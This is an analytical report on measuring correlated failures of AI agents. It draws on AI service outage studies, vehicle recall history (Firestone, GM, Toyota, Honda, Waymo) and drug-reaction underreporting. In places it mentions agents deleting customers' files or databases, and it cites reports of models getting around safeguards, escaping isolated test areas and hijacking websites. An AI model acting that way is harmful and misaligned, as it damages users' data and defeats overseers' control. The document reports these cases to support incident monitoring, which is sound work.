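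The other two bugs began on 25 August. One occasionally corrupted the text, for instance by putting Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The other exposed a hidden compiler fault that interfered with how the model chose its next words. Anthropic confirmed this for Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to other models. Neither bug reached customers on Amazon's or Google's platforms. An analyst grouping complaints by date would probably have merged the two bugs into one event, while an analyst grouping them by symptom might have split each bug into several events. Anthropic's engineers found that the mixture of symptoms, at different rates on different platforms, did not point to a single cause.

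Complete outages are easier to date. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) studied eight services from three providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It examined how often services failed at the same time and found that OpenAI isolated failures in one service from its others better than Anthropic did. Failures at both companies also followed weekly and monthly patterns. Because these patterns can make independent outages overlap, an analyst should compare the number of overlaps with the number expected for that day of the week.

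Microsoft's internal records cover more kinds of fault. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Of the severe incidents they classified by hand, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% a failed deployment, and 14.5% "invalid inference", where the model returned bad output. Only invalid inference comes close to a fault of agent behaviour, and automatic monitoring suits it least, since users often had to report it. People rather than monitors detected 38.3% of all the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. A record built from automatic alerts would therefore cover outages best and be least complete for the faults that most resemble an agent's mistakes.

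The repair may also fail to show what caused an incident. Chen and colleagues attributed 21.5% of the severe incidents to bugs in code, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code, because engineers under time pressure often restored an earlier version instead. An analyst who inferred causes from repairs would misclassify many code bugs.

In another Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that serves AI models. They traced about 60% to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and about 20% to infrastructure such as faulty machines. About 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, an address through which customers reach a model. They read this as evidence that faults were effectively contained.

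That reading is reasonable for endpoints, but many customers can share an endpoint, so it does not show that 96% of the incidents were isolated for customers. The percentage also counts each incident once, however many endpoints it hit, so the few wider ones could still account for much of the damage. If the other six incidents hit 20 endpoints each, they would be responsible for 44% of all the endpoint failures. The study also covers only incidents that Microsoft graded 2 or 2.5 on a scale where 0 is the most critical, so it excludes any graded 0 or 1 in those months, which might well have been the widest.

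Older records from Microsoft show how many reports one fault can generate. *Assess and Summarize* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 6,000 outages in 18 of its cloud systems between January 2020 and October 2022. Each outage had 9.36 linked incidents on average, and a quarter had more than ten. An incident here is a ticket that a monitor or an engineer opens when part of the system goes wrong. In one case, an email service lost its connection to a database at 14:20, and between 14:28 and 17:06 five other teams' services recorded five separate problems. These figures don't show how many customers each outage affected, since one ticket can cover thousands of customers and several tickets can cover the same ones. The average is high partly because Microsoft declares an outage only when a problem affects customers or several services.

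The public registries combine many victims into one record, but a ticket system splits a single fault across many tickets, so treating each ticket as a separate fault would overstate how often faults coincide. Jin and colleagues grouped related tickets using rules written by engineers, a map of components linked in past outages, and a machine-learning model. A provider could group agent incidents similarly, but past links would help little when a new version or tool connects customers who previously had nothing in common.

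These sources differ in what they count and in how close they come to an agent's own behaviour:

| Evidence | What it counts | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three bugs, 2025 | Requests and users affected | Service faults that damaged the model's output |
| Outages of eight public AI services | Outages of each service | Service faults |
| Microsoft's generative AI incidents, 2020–2024 | Incident tickets | Mostly service faults; 14.5% of severe ones involved bad output |
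| Microsoft's AI serving incidents, 2025 | Incidents and the endpoints they affected | Service faults |
| Microsoft's cloud outages, 2020–2022 | Tickets linked to each outage | General cloud faults |

None of them counts unauthorised or harmful actions by agents, but a service fault can lead to one. For example, if a server times out before confirming an agent's payment, the agent may pay again. In the shock model, the outage determines how many deployments are exposed, and q is the proportion of agents that respond harmfully to the missing confirmation. Outage records could supply the number of exposed deployments but not q.

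Comparing cloud regions could help with the second. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) collected 3,087 public reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and used AI models to extract details such as the service and times of each incident and, for Amazon and Microsoft, the location. Suppose two regions each have 5,000 deployments and normally about five agent incidents a day. If an outage hits one region, which has 45 agent incidents that day while the other has five, the outage probably caused about 40 of them, so q is about 0.008. Comparing the two regions controls for anything else that changed everywhere that day, such as a new model version.

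The comparison depends on assigning each outage to the right region. GPT-3.5, an older model, correctly identified the location in Amazon's reports 48% of the time from detailed instructions alone, but 97% of the time when the instructions included worked examples. An error puts exposed customers in the unaffected group, which makes the outage look less harmful than it was.

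## What do vehicle recalls and warranty data teach?

Carmakers and regulators have spent decades looking for shared faults in products that fail rarely and far apart. Two cars can leave a factory with the same weak part and break down three years and a thousand miles apart. Each owner sees a single breakdown, which could have many causes, but someone who collects the reports may notice that the broken cars share a part, factory or build date. A vehicle defect is usually a shared weakness, and the design or production batch is its coupling factor.

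Investigators find such defects mainly by comparing failure rates. Suppose a carmaker sells 500,000 cars of one model and 50 of them have a steering failure, while similar models have about ten failures per 500,000. Investigators would then split the 50 failures by supplier and build date. If 45 occurred in the 100,000 cars built one spring, that batch has 450 failures per million cars, compared with 12.5 per million for the rest. They would then ask what the factory changed that spring.

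American law accepts a part's failure record as evidence of a defect. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors vehicles, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". The record alone can be enough, without any finding about the engineering cause, according to *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The failures need not be a large share of the parts sold. Whether their number is significant depends on the failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to safety.

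### Early-warning reports

Congress gave NHTSA a regular supply of failure data through the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. It passed the law in October 2000, a month after a Senate hearing on failures of Firestone tyres, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2002), which audits the Department of Transportation. Companies that make at least 5,000 cars or other light vehicles a year must now report to NHTSA every quarter. NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023) lists what they must send:

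- production numbers
- details of each claim or notice of a death or injury
- counts of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports, which are accounts of a fault written by the manufacturer's staff or dealers
- copies of the field reports that did not come from dealers.

Manufacturers break the counts down by make, model, model year and 25 categories of fault, from steering to seat belts.

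Vehicle production numbers supply exposure data, which public registries of AI incidents lack. NHTSA divides the number of related incidents by the number of affected vehicles to get a frequency, and checks whether that frequency is rising. It then combines the frequency with the severity of the hazard to decide which problems to investigate first.

The screening has often been weaker than the data. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) reports that one NHTSA employee read all of the nearly 78,000 consumer complaints handled in 2014, or about 330 each working day. The employee decided within seconds whether each complaint needed more attention, and passed about 10% to eight specialists. NHTSA also ran five statistical tests on the manufacturers' data, but it had not established what results the tests on the counts would give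 if there were no defects. If it tested 500 models in 24 categories each quarter, with a threshold that chance alone exceeds 1% of the time, it would get about 120 alarms a quarter even if every vehicle were sound. Staff who didn't know that number could not tell whether 130 alarms were a cause for concern.

NHTSA later adopted the process based on frequency and severity, but the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) found that the agency still had not fully implemented it.

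After two decades of early-warning reports, NHTSA concluded that copies of individual reports were among the most useful data and that counts of complaints and field reports were the least useful. Staff can't trace a count back to particular vehicles, so they can't check what the failures had in common. Similarly, AI agent providers would help analysts more by sharing individual records, including the version and tools involved, than by publishing monthly totals.

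Counts can also raise false alarms after a fault has been found. When a manufacturer repairs every car of a model as a precaution, the repairs enter the data as warranty claims and often trigger NHTSA's test for unusual trends. If an AI provider gave every customer a refund after a faulty update, a count of refunds would similarly overstate how many agents had failed.

### Firestone: a small cluster with the same details

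In the summer of 1998 Sam Boyden, a claims analyst at the insurer State Farm, received one call in June and three in July about Firestone ATX tyres whose tread had separated. State Farm's claims staff made such calls when they noticed something unusual. Boyden looked through earlier calls and found 17 more reports of the same failure. He later told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that he had emailed NHTSA about the 21 reports on 22 July 1998. They included two deaths, and 14 of them involved Ford Explorers, a sport utility vehicle (SUV).

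NHTSA opened an investigation on 2 May 2000, more than 21 months after the email. By then it knew of 90 reports, including 33 crashes and four deaths. On 9 August Firestone announced a recall of about 14.4 million tyres and estimated that 6.5 million of them were still in use. By September 2001, complaints to NHTSA had linked the recalled tyres and similar models to 192 deaths.

The calls alone were weak evidence. If an insurer's staff phone in 300 unusual claims a month about 1,000 different products, three or four products would get at least three calls each month by chance. The 17 earlier reports made the case much stronger because they described the same failure of the same tyre. Someone who notices three odd deletions by AI agents in a week could likewise search older reports for the same action, model version and tool.

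No organisation had put all the reports together. State Farm could spot the problem more easily because it insured about one in five American cars and its reports identified the type of tyre, which many complaints to NHTSA did not. Ford had received complaints about tread separation from the Middle East since July 1997, and it later replaced tyres there, in Southeast Asia and in South America. But it didn't tell NHTSA about these replacements until the summer of 2000.

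Fourteen of the 21 reports involved Explorers, but this did not show whether the vehicle or the tyre was at fault, because Ford fitted ATX tyres to many Explorers as standard. A better comparison is with the Goodyear tyres that Ford fitted to about half of the Explorers it built between 1995 and 1997. NHTSA found almost no claims of tread separation among those Explorers. The tyre therefore mattered, although the vehicle could still affect how often a failing tyre led to a crash.

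### General Motors: one fault under many labels

Starting in February 2014, General Motors (GM) recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This cut the engine and disabled the airbags. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

NHTSA had received complaints about the fault since 2003, but staff at GM and NHTSA's contractors had filed similar reports under different categories. The DOT Office of Inspector General found these examples:

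| Report | Category |
|---|---|
| A knee touched the key holder of a 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt and the car stalled | Engine and engine cooling |
| A knee touched the key ring of a 2006 Pontiac Solstice and the ignition turned off | Electrical |
| A GM bulletin to dealers about keys turning by accident | Steering |
| A knee touched the keys of a 2003 Saturn Ion and the engine shut off | Headlight switch, and "unknown or other" |
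| A fatal crash in a 2005 Cobalt in which the airbags failed to open | None of the listed systems |

Splitting reports in this way can hide a large problem. Suppose five categories each receive about 100 reports a quarter, with a standard deviation of about ten. A fault that adds 40 reports to one category stands out because it raises the count by about four standard deviations. If the 40 reports are spread evenly over all five categories, each count rises by only eight, which is less than one standard deviation.

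In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating the fatal Cobalt crash read five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalts switching off, and concluded that the switch had probably kept the airbags from opening. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the trooper's report that year, but neither noted the link. In November, an NHTSA panel declined to investigate the airbags after one of its investigators found that the Cobalt and the Ion had about as many airbag complaints as similar cars. That comparison combined complaints from every cause, so it could easily miss a cause specific to these cars.

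Another mistake made the fault harder to trace. GM approved a stronger switch in 2006 but kept the old part number, so anyone who compared cars by part number treated two designs as one. If the old switch failed in 10 of every 10,000 cars and the new one in 2, an even mix would show 6 failures per 10,000, and the part number would not reveal that most came from the old design. GM's first recall, in February 2014, covered some cars from 2005 to 2007, and within seven weeks GM had extended it to models from 2003 to 2011.

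Incident records for AI agents could have both problems. Different people might file an agent's deletion of a customer's database under "data loss", "security" or "tool error". A provider can also change the software around a model without changing the model's name, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Analysts therefore need a written description of each incident as well as a category, and an identifier that changes whenever any part of the system does.

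### Toyota: complaints that follow the news

Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick. As the recalls made the news, many more drivers complained that their cars had accelerated on their own, and some suspected the electronic throttle. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) reports that concern in Congress about how NHTSA had handled the recalls helped prompt an audit in February 2010. The auditors concluded that NHTSA had followed its established procedures, but they recommended improvements.

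NHTSA asked NASA engineers to help examine the electronics. In February 2011 the two agencies announced that they had found no electronic fault that could produce the large, sudden accelerations drivers described. The engineers added that failing to find such a fault did not prove that none existed.

Publicity can multiply complaints whether or not a product is defective, so a surge of complaints after a news story is poor evidence of a new fault. Firestone's tyres did have a defect, but complaints about them rose faster than the tyres could plausibly have been getting worse. NHTSA knew of 90 reports when it opened its investigation in May 2000. By 15 August, six days after the recall announcement, it was examining 779 complaints, according to Insurance Journal (2000).

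Sorting complaints by event date helps separate recent events from older ones that people report only after publicity. Suppose drivers normally send 10 complaints a month, and 100 arrive in the month after a television report. If 70 of these describe events from earlier years and 30 describe events from that month, complaints rose tenfold by report date but only threefold by event date. Even the threefold rise could be stimulated reporting, because drivers who have just seen the story are more likely to report a new event.

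### Counting failures by age and version

Firestone argued that its newer Wilderness AT tyres failed less often than the recalled ones. NHTSA objected that the newer tyres had spent less time on the road, and tread usually separated only after several years of use. So it compared tyres from the same factory at the same age, 56 months after production began. At the factories in Wilson, North Carolina, and Joliette, Quebec, the Wilderness AT tyres had as many claims per tyre as the recalled ATX tyres, and in some cases far more.

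The same comparison works for AI agents if the model version takes the place of the production batch:

| Vehicle data | Equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Production batch | Model version, including the software around it |
| Age of the vehicle | Time since release, or since the customer's own update |
| Number of vehicles in use | Deployments still running the version |
| Miles driven | Task-hours or tool calls |
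| Repair or recall | Software update, or removal of a permission |

In the following example, 10,000 deployments start on a new version and gradually leave it for the next one. Four months after the release, an analyst has 53 incident reports:

| Month since release | Deployments on the version | Reports so far | Share of incidents reported by now | Estimated incidents | Incidents per 1,000 deployments |
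|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 16 | 100% | 16 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 12 | 80% | 15 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 5 | 50% | 10 | 5.0 |

Dividing the 53 reports by the 10,000 original deployments gives 5.3 per 1,000. This is too low because most customers left before the fourth month. Dividing each month's reports by the deployments still on the version, then adding the four rates, gives 8.9 per 1,000. NHTSA made a similar correction for tyres. Many had worn out after about five years, so dividing claims by all the tyres made understated the risk for those still on the road.

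The analyst also needs to allow for incidents that customers have not reported yet. Kalbfleisch, Lawless and Robinson published a method for this in 1991, using warranty claims. The analyst estimates the share of incidents that customers report within one month, two months and so on, then divides recent reports by the share that should have arrived by now. The fourth month has 5 reports, and 50% should have arrived by now, so the estimate for that month is about 10 incidents. The corrected total is 12 per 1,000 deployments, more than twice the first estimate.

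The total of 12 per 1,000 is the mean cumulative number of failures. A deployment that stayed on the version for all four months would have 0.012 incidents on average. In symbols, it is

M(a) = Σ rᵢ/(nᵢ·gᵢ),

where the sum runs over the months up to age a, rᵢ is the number of reports about incidents in month i, nᵢ is the number of deployments still on the version, and gᵢ is the share of that month's incidents that customers have reported by now. The formula also works when one deployment has several incidents.

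Suppose the next version has had 3 incidents per 1,000 deployments in its first month. The older version had 2 per 1,000 in its first month, so the new version's incident rate is 50% higher at the same age. Comparing its 3 incidents per 1,000 with the older version's total of 12 would make it look four times safer.

The corrections depend on assumptions that can be wrong. If news coverage makes customers report sooner, an analyst who expects half the reports to arrive later may double a count that is already complete. Estimates of reporting delay should come from incidents old enough for nearly all their reports to have arrived, because the slowest reports of recent incidents are still missing. Vehicle reporting rules add another delay, because manufacturers send copies of field reports quarterly. NHTSA says this can delay the discovery of a defect by as much as 90 days, and it has proposed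 monthly reports instead.

Customers who stay on an old version may also differ from those who leave. The rate in the example rises from 2 to 5 per 1,000, perhaps because the careful customers updated first. With only five reports, the rate in the fourth month could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7 per 1,000, even if the incidents were independent. If one event caused all five, the uncertainty would be greater.

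### From production batches to a correlation

Differences between batches can also be turned into a correlation. Suppose the probability of failure varies from batch to batch, with a mean of p and a variance of V. Two products from the same batch then have

ρ = V/[p(1−p)].

NHTSA found that tread separation claims on Firestone ATX tyres reached about 1,000 per million for those made in Decatur, Illinois, and approached 200 per million for Wilson and 100 per million for Joliette. A rough calculation that weights the three factories equally gives a p of about 0.00043 and a ρ of about 0.0004. Knowing that one tyre failed would therefore nearly double the estimated chance that another from the same factory did. For a million tyres from one factory, the dispersion index F would be about 375.

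This ρ covers failures over several years of use. As with other shared weaknesses, the daily correlation would be close to zero. The estimate also uses only three factories, and most of it comes from Decatur. The tyres were not all the same age, and claims missed some failures.

The factory may not explain the whole difference either. A retired Firestone vice president, Robert Martin, testified that Decatur's tyres seemed worse because most had gone to Explorers in the southeast and southwest, according to Just Auto's *Firestone executive sheds new light*. NHTSA also found that most failures occurred in southern states, where heat is harder on tyres. Firestone needed to know which explanation was right before it could decide whether to fix the factory or the design.

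For AI agents, an analyst could apply the same formula to the failure rates of successive model versions, each measured at the same age. This would reveal the shared weaknesses that daily counts miss.

### One driver in thousands of cars

Self-driving fleets are the closest existing parallel to many AI agents running on one model. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, uses the same driving system throughout its fleet. When NHTSA and Waymo find a fault in that system, the recall can cover every car, and the repair is usually a software update.

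| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2,895 in NHTSA's later review | Drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin |
| June 2026 | Almost 4,000 | Entered closed freeway construction zones several times in San Francisco and Phoenix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes 11 times |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals |

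The June recall was Waymo's fourth in 28 months, according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026). ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that NHTSA considered every recalled car to have the fault. Waymo then filed two recalls on the same day in November, which covered its whole fleet, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026) reports the 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo had no final fix for that fault by late November and was keeping its cars off freeways.

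The size of a recall is a poor guide to how many cars fail together. The closed-lane recall covered 4,488 cars because they all had the same software, but there were only 11 entries into closed lanes, about one for every 400 cars. An analyst who recorded the recall as a single event with 4,488 failures would calculate a very high correlation. If the 11 entries happened on different days, the daily correlation would be close to zero.

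The correlation could still be high in some conditions. California's vehicle regulator said that three Waymo cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Cars with the same driving system are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. How often they fail together depends mostly on how many reach such a closure on the same day. If hundreds of cars used a freeway on a night when road crews closed it in an unfamiliar way, the fault could cause a cluster of failures within hours.

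Software repairs also need checking. Waymo said it had finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 to make them stop for school buses. A year later NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix had worked, after finding that most of the reported incidents had occurred since that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fix evidently did not remove the problem, but it may have reduced it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the three months before an update and 30 in the twelve months after it. Most came after the update, yet the monthly rate fell from 6.7 to 2.5. If the fleet also drove more miles per month after the update, the rate per mile fell even further.

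### Where the comparison breaks down

Tyres of many ages are on the road at once, which helps investigators separate the effect of age from the effect of the date. A heatwave raises failures among tyres of every age in the same week, while ageing raises failures in each batch when it reaches a certain age. Investigators can't make this comparison if an AI provider updates every customer at once. If all customers receive a version on 1 March, a rise in incidents on 31 March could come from something that builds up over 30 days of use or from customers' month-end accounts. There would also be no customers on the old version to compare with. Releasing the update in stages solves both problems, because customers who receive it two weeks later provide a comparison until then and reach their thirtieth day in mid-April.

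An AI provider may also replace a model version within months, before a slow fault appears. Firestone improved its tyres in the spring of 1998, but in October 2001 NHTSA still couldn't tell from field data whether the change had worked, because the tyres rarely failed in their first three years. Software doesn't wear out as rubber does, but the risk can still grow with time, for example if customers give an agent more permissions as they come to trust it.

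Vehicles are much easier to count than AI agents because each car has a serial number and manufacturers report how many they make. For most AI agents, regulators have neither serial numbers nor production counts. But vehicle data has gaps too. NHTSA found that the product names in production data don't always match those in failure reports, which makes rates harder to calculate. Its 2002 rules for reporting manufacturers' communications also don't specify which over-the-air software updates a manufacturer must report, so a regulator can know which car crashed without knowing which software it was running.

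Agents on the same model version also vary far more than cars of the same model, because customers choose their own prompts, tools and permissions. The Firestone case involved a simpler form of this problem, as the tyres failed less often on Ford's Ranger pickups than on Explorers, partly because Explorers carried heavier loads at lower tyre pressures. A tread separation was also less likely to cause a crash on a pickup, so NHTSA limited its defect finding to tyres on SUVs. Similarly, an agent's mistake does more damage when the agent has permission to delete files.

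NHTSA could treat SUVs and pickups separately because there were only two groups. Ten model versions, 50 tools and five permission settings make 2,500 combinations, so 100 incidents would average one for every 25 combinations. Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts of an AI system whenever its model, prompt or tools change, because earlier evidence may no longer apply. If analysts followed that principle strictly, a customer who rewrote a prompt would create a new batch of one, which is too small to estimate a failure rate from. To get usable estimates, analysts have to assume that some differences between deployments don't matter, then check that assumption against the incidents.

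## What does underreporting do to the estimate?

The calculations so far have mostly treated the incident record as complete. Real records are incomplete because people miss some incidents and keep others private, and some reports arrive after the analyst has finished counting.

These losses multiply. Suppose customers notice 25% of their agents' incidents and report 25% of those, and 80% of the reports arrive in time. The analyst then sees 5% of the incidents. A law that made customers report everything they noticed would raise that share to 20%. Most of the other 80% would be missing because no customer had noticed them.

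Some incidents go unnoticed, which makes them hard to study. OpenAI had AI models review users' conversations and found some misbehaviour that the users appeared unable to perceive. Something similar happens in medicine. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives* describes a survey in which 55 of 132 health professionals had never reported a suspected side effect. Of those 55, 43 said they would have reported one if they had noticed it. Some may have overstated their willingness to report, but the answers suggest that many side effects go unreported because nobody recognises them.

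*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an average reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving self-driving cars, but a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. Late reports lower the counts for recent weeks, and the resulting unevenness can look like clustering. Suppose independent failures lead to an average of ten reports a week, but only half the reports for the last ten weeks of the year have arrived. The weekly dispersion index F is then about 1.4 instead of 1. An analyst can correct for known delays, as is done with warranty claims, but not for incidents that are never reported.

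### When every incident is equally likely to reach the record

Let an average of m deployments fail each week, with a variance of F·m. If each failure independently reaches the record with probability q, the analyst counts q·m failures a week on average. The variance of that count has two parts. Chance decides which failures reach the record, which contributes q(1−q)m, and the real variation in failures contributes q²Fm. Adding these and dividing by q·m gives

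observed F = 1 + q(F − 1).

Underreporting also shrinks the correlation. Two failures appear together in the record only if both are reported, so the covariance is multiplied by q². When failures are rare, the variance of each deployment's recorded failures is multiplied by about q. The observed correlation is therefore about q·ρ.

For 10,000 deployments with a true weekly F of 4, the formulas give:

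| Share of incidents reported | Observed F | Observed ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 0.0003 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.00015 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 0.00006 |
| 5% | 1.15 | 0.000015 |

In a year of weekly counts, F has to reach about 1.4 to stand out from chance, so an analyst would miss an F of 1.15. Detecting an F of 1.15 would take about seven years of weekly counts, and few agents stay the same for that long. If failures cluster within single days, a year of daily counts might be just enough.

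Reporting rates this low are normal in medicine. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects found by intensive monitoring with those that reached official reporting systems. The median estimate was that 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. If AI agent failures were reported at the same rates and the true F were 4, the observed F would be 1.18 at the median and between 1.06 and 1.54 across the middle half.

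Even serious drug reactions often went unreported. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median share unreported was 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4% of those cases reached the national monitoring programme.

An analyst who knows q can reverse the formula and calculate F as 1 + (observed F − 1)/q, but dividing by a small q magnifies errors. If the observed F is 1.15 and q could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the true F could be from 2.5 to 8.5. Chance matters even more, because an observed F of 1.15 could easily have been 1.55 in another year, which at 5% reporting would raise the corrected value from 4 to 12.

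Underreporting can distort the beta factor much less than it distorts ρ. In the earlier example of 100 events among 1,000 customers, shared events caused 73% of customer failures. With 5% reporting, an event that hit five customers would usually produce no reports, and an event that hit 100 would produce about five. If the analyst could still tell which reports came from the same event, about 62% of the reported failures would appear to be shared. The observed ρ, by contrast, would fall to a twentieth of its true value.

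### When reporting rises everywhere at once

These formulas assume that the reporting rate stays constant. If it rises and falls for all customers together, independent failures look correlated. Let r be the average number of reports a week, and let c be the standard deviation of the reporting rate divided by its mean. When failures are independent,

observed F = 1 + r·c².

A change in how often customers report failures can affect the counts in the same way as a hidden factor that changes every deployment's risk, so we can't tell from the counts alone whether agents failed more often in some weeks or customers only reported more.

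Suppose 10,000 deployments have 70 independent failures a week and customers normally report 5% of them, or 3.5 a week. After a widely read story about agents deleting files, customers report 25% for four weeks, or 17.5 a week. This stimulated reporting raises F for the year to about 4.

| True F | Reporting rate over the year | Observed F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% every week | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5% every week | 1.15 |
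| 1 | 5%, but 25% for four weeks | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5%, but 25% for four weeks | 4.4 |

Correcting for underreporting would make the error worse. The average reporting rate in the third row is 6.5%. An analyst who knew this average but not that the rate had changed would estimate the true F at about 47, although the failures were independent.

Sorting incidents by the date they happened removes old cases that publicity brings to light, as with the complaints about Toyota. It does not help when a provider searches its old logs, because providers delete old logs and so the search often covers only part of the past. If the provider searches eight weeks of logs and finds half of the incidents in them, those weeks will each have 35 recorded incidents instead of 3.5. The weekly F is then about 16, even if every incident is correctly dated.

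Another approach is to measure publicity and adjust for it. Abraham and colleagues adjusted counts of deepfake incidents for the number of Google searches for "deepfake" and the availability of deepfake software. The raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series shifted in March 2022. With AI agents, this adjustment could remove real correlation between failures. An update that deletes thousands of customers' files will make the news, so adjusting for news coverage could hide the failures it caused.

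Incident databases can also create publicity. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post on the AI Incident Database's site that said deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found fraud on an industrial scale. Articles like this can prompt more reports, which enter the database.

Low reporting hides correlation between failures, and changes in reporting can make failures look more correlated than they are. Unless analysts measure the reporting process, they can't tell whether the true ρ is higher or lower than their estimate.

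### Incidents that companies know about

Companies can leave many incidents unreported even when the law requires them to report, as Honda did with its reports to NHTSA. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) announced that Honda would pay $70 million in penalties, half for failing to report 1,729 claims of death or injury between 2003 and 2014 and half for failing to report certain warranty claims. Honda (2014) said it had reported 1,144 death and injury claims over the same period, so the regulator had received only about 40% of them all.

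The missing claims were not a random sample. Klein (2014) traced many of them to Honda's software in *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting*. The software skipped any claim without a date in the "written claim received" field, because the law did not require Honda to report claims made only orally. But staff often opened a file after a phone call and did not fill in that field when a written claim followed. The software also skipped claims that staff had filed under the general heading "brakes", but included those under more detailed headings such as "lack of anti-lock brakes".

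Honda's *Response to NHTSA's November 3, 2014 Special Order* (2014) attributes 431 of the missing claims to these data-entry and coding faults. The other 1,298 were missing because Honda had interpreted the rules narrowly. For example, it did not count a police report as notice of a possible defect if its own staff had obtained the report.

The formula with a single q does not cover this kind of loss. If an AI provider's software skipped every incident filed under "tools", a broken tool could cause failures at 1,000 customers and none would be recorded, while shared failures in other categories would remain fully visible. We could not tell from the average reporting rate which shared causes were missing.

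NHTSA's staff spotted the gap by comparing Honda's regular reports with a separate summary Honda had sent in December 2011, which covered deaths and injuries from ruptured Takata air bag inflators. About half a dozen cases in the summary were missing from the regular reports. Two involved cars too old for the reporting rules, but at least some of the others should have been reported. The software had therefore lost several reports about the same defect. Honda did not begin a full audit until September 2014.

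NHTSA's *Consent Order* gave Honda 60 days to supply the missing death and injury reports. Honda had previously reported an average of 26 claims a quarter. If all 1,729 missing claims arrived in one quarter, an analyst counting claims by arrival date would see about 66 times the usual number.

AI developers also release incidents in batches. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had largely treated misbehaviour by its models as a research question and needed standards for when to share incidents. Official reporting may not make the public record complete. According to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, reports under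 the European rules go to the authorities rather than the public, and the rules' categories don't cover misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm.

Because disclosure is largely voluntary, the public record partly reflects which companies choose to publish. Of the 24 incidents from public sources in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared only two more, both anonymously. Comparing developers by counting these incidents would penalise the one that disclosed the most.

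The number of undisclosed incidents may be very large. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 26 September, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The article relies on unnamed sources and counts any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting around safeguards, escaping from isolated test areas or hijacking websites.

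That definition is much broader than the one used here. The count combines real use with internal tests, including some in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. It also includes failed attempts, and most of the cases had caused no known harm. Companies run so many tests that even rare misbehaviour adds up. A model that misbehaves in 2% of a million test runs would produce 20,000 incidents.

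The Axios count therefore can't be used to estimate the reporting rate q. Dividing the Agent Incident Registry's 92 failures without an adversary by 20,000 gives about 0.5%, but 87 of the 92 did real harm, while the 20,000 includes unsuccessful attempts during tests. To estimate q, an analyst would need to know how many of the undisclosed cases were incidents in customers' deployments, and when they happened.

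### News reports against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case where a public database can be compared with a fuller record. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come mainly from the media. The comparison covered 85 months, by their count.

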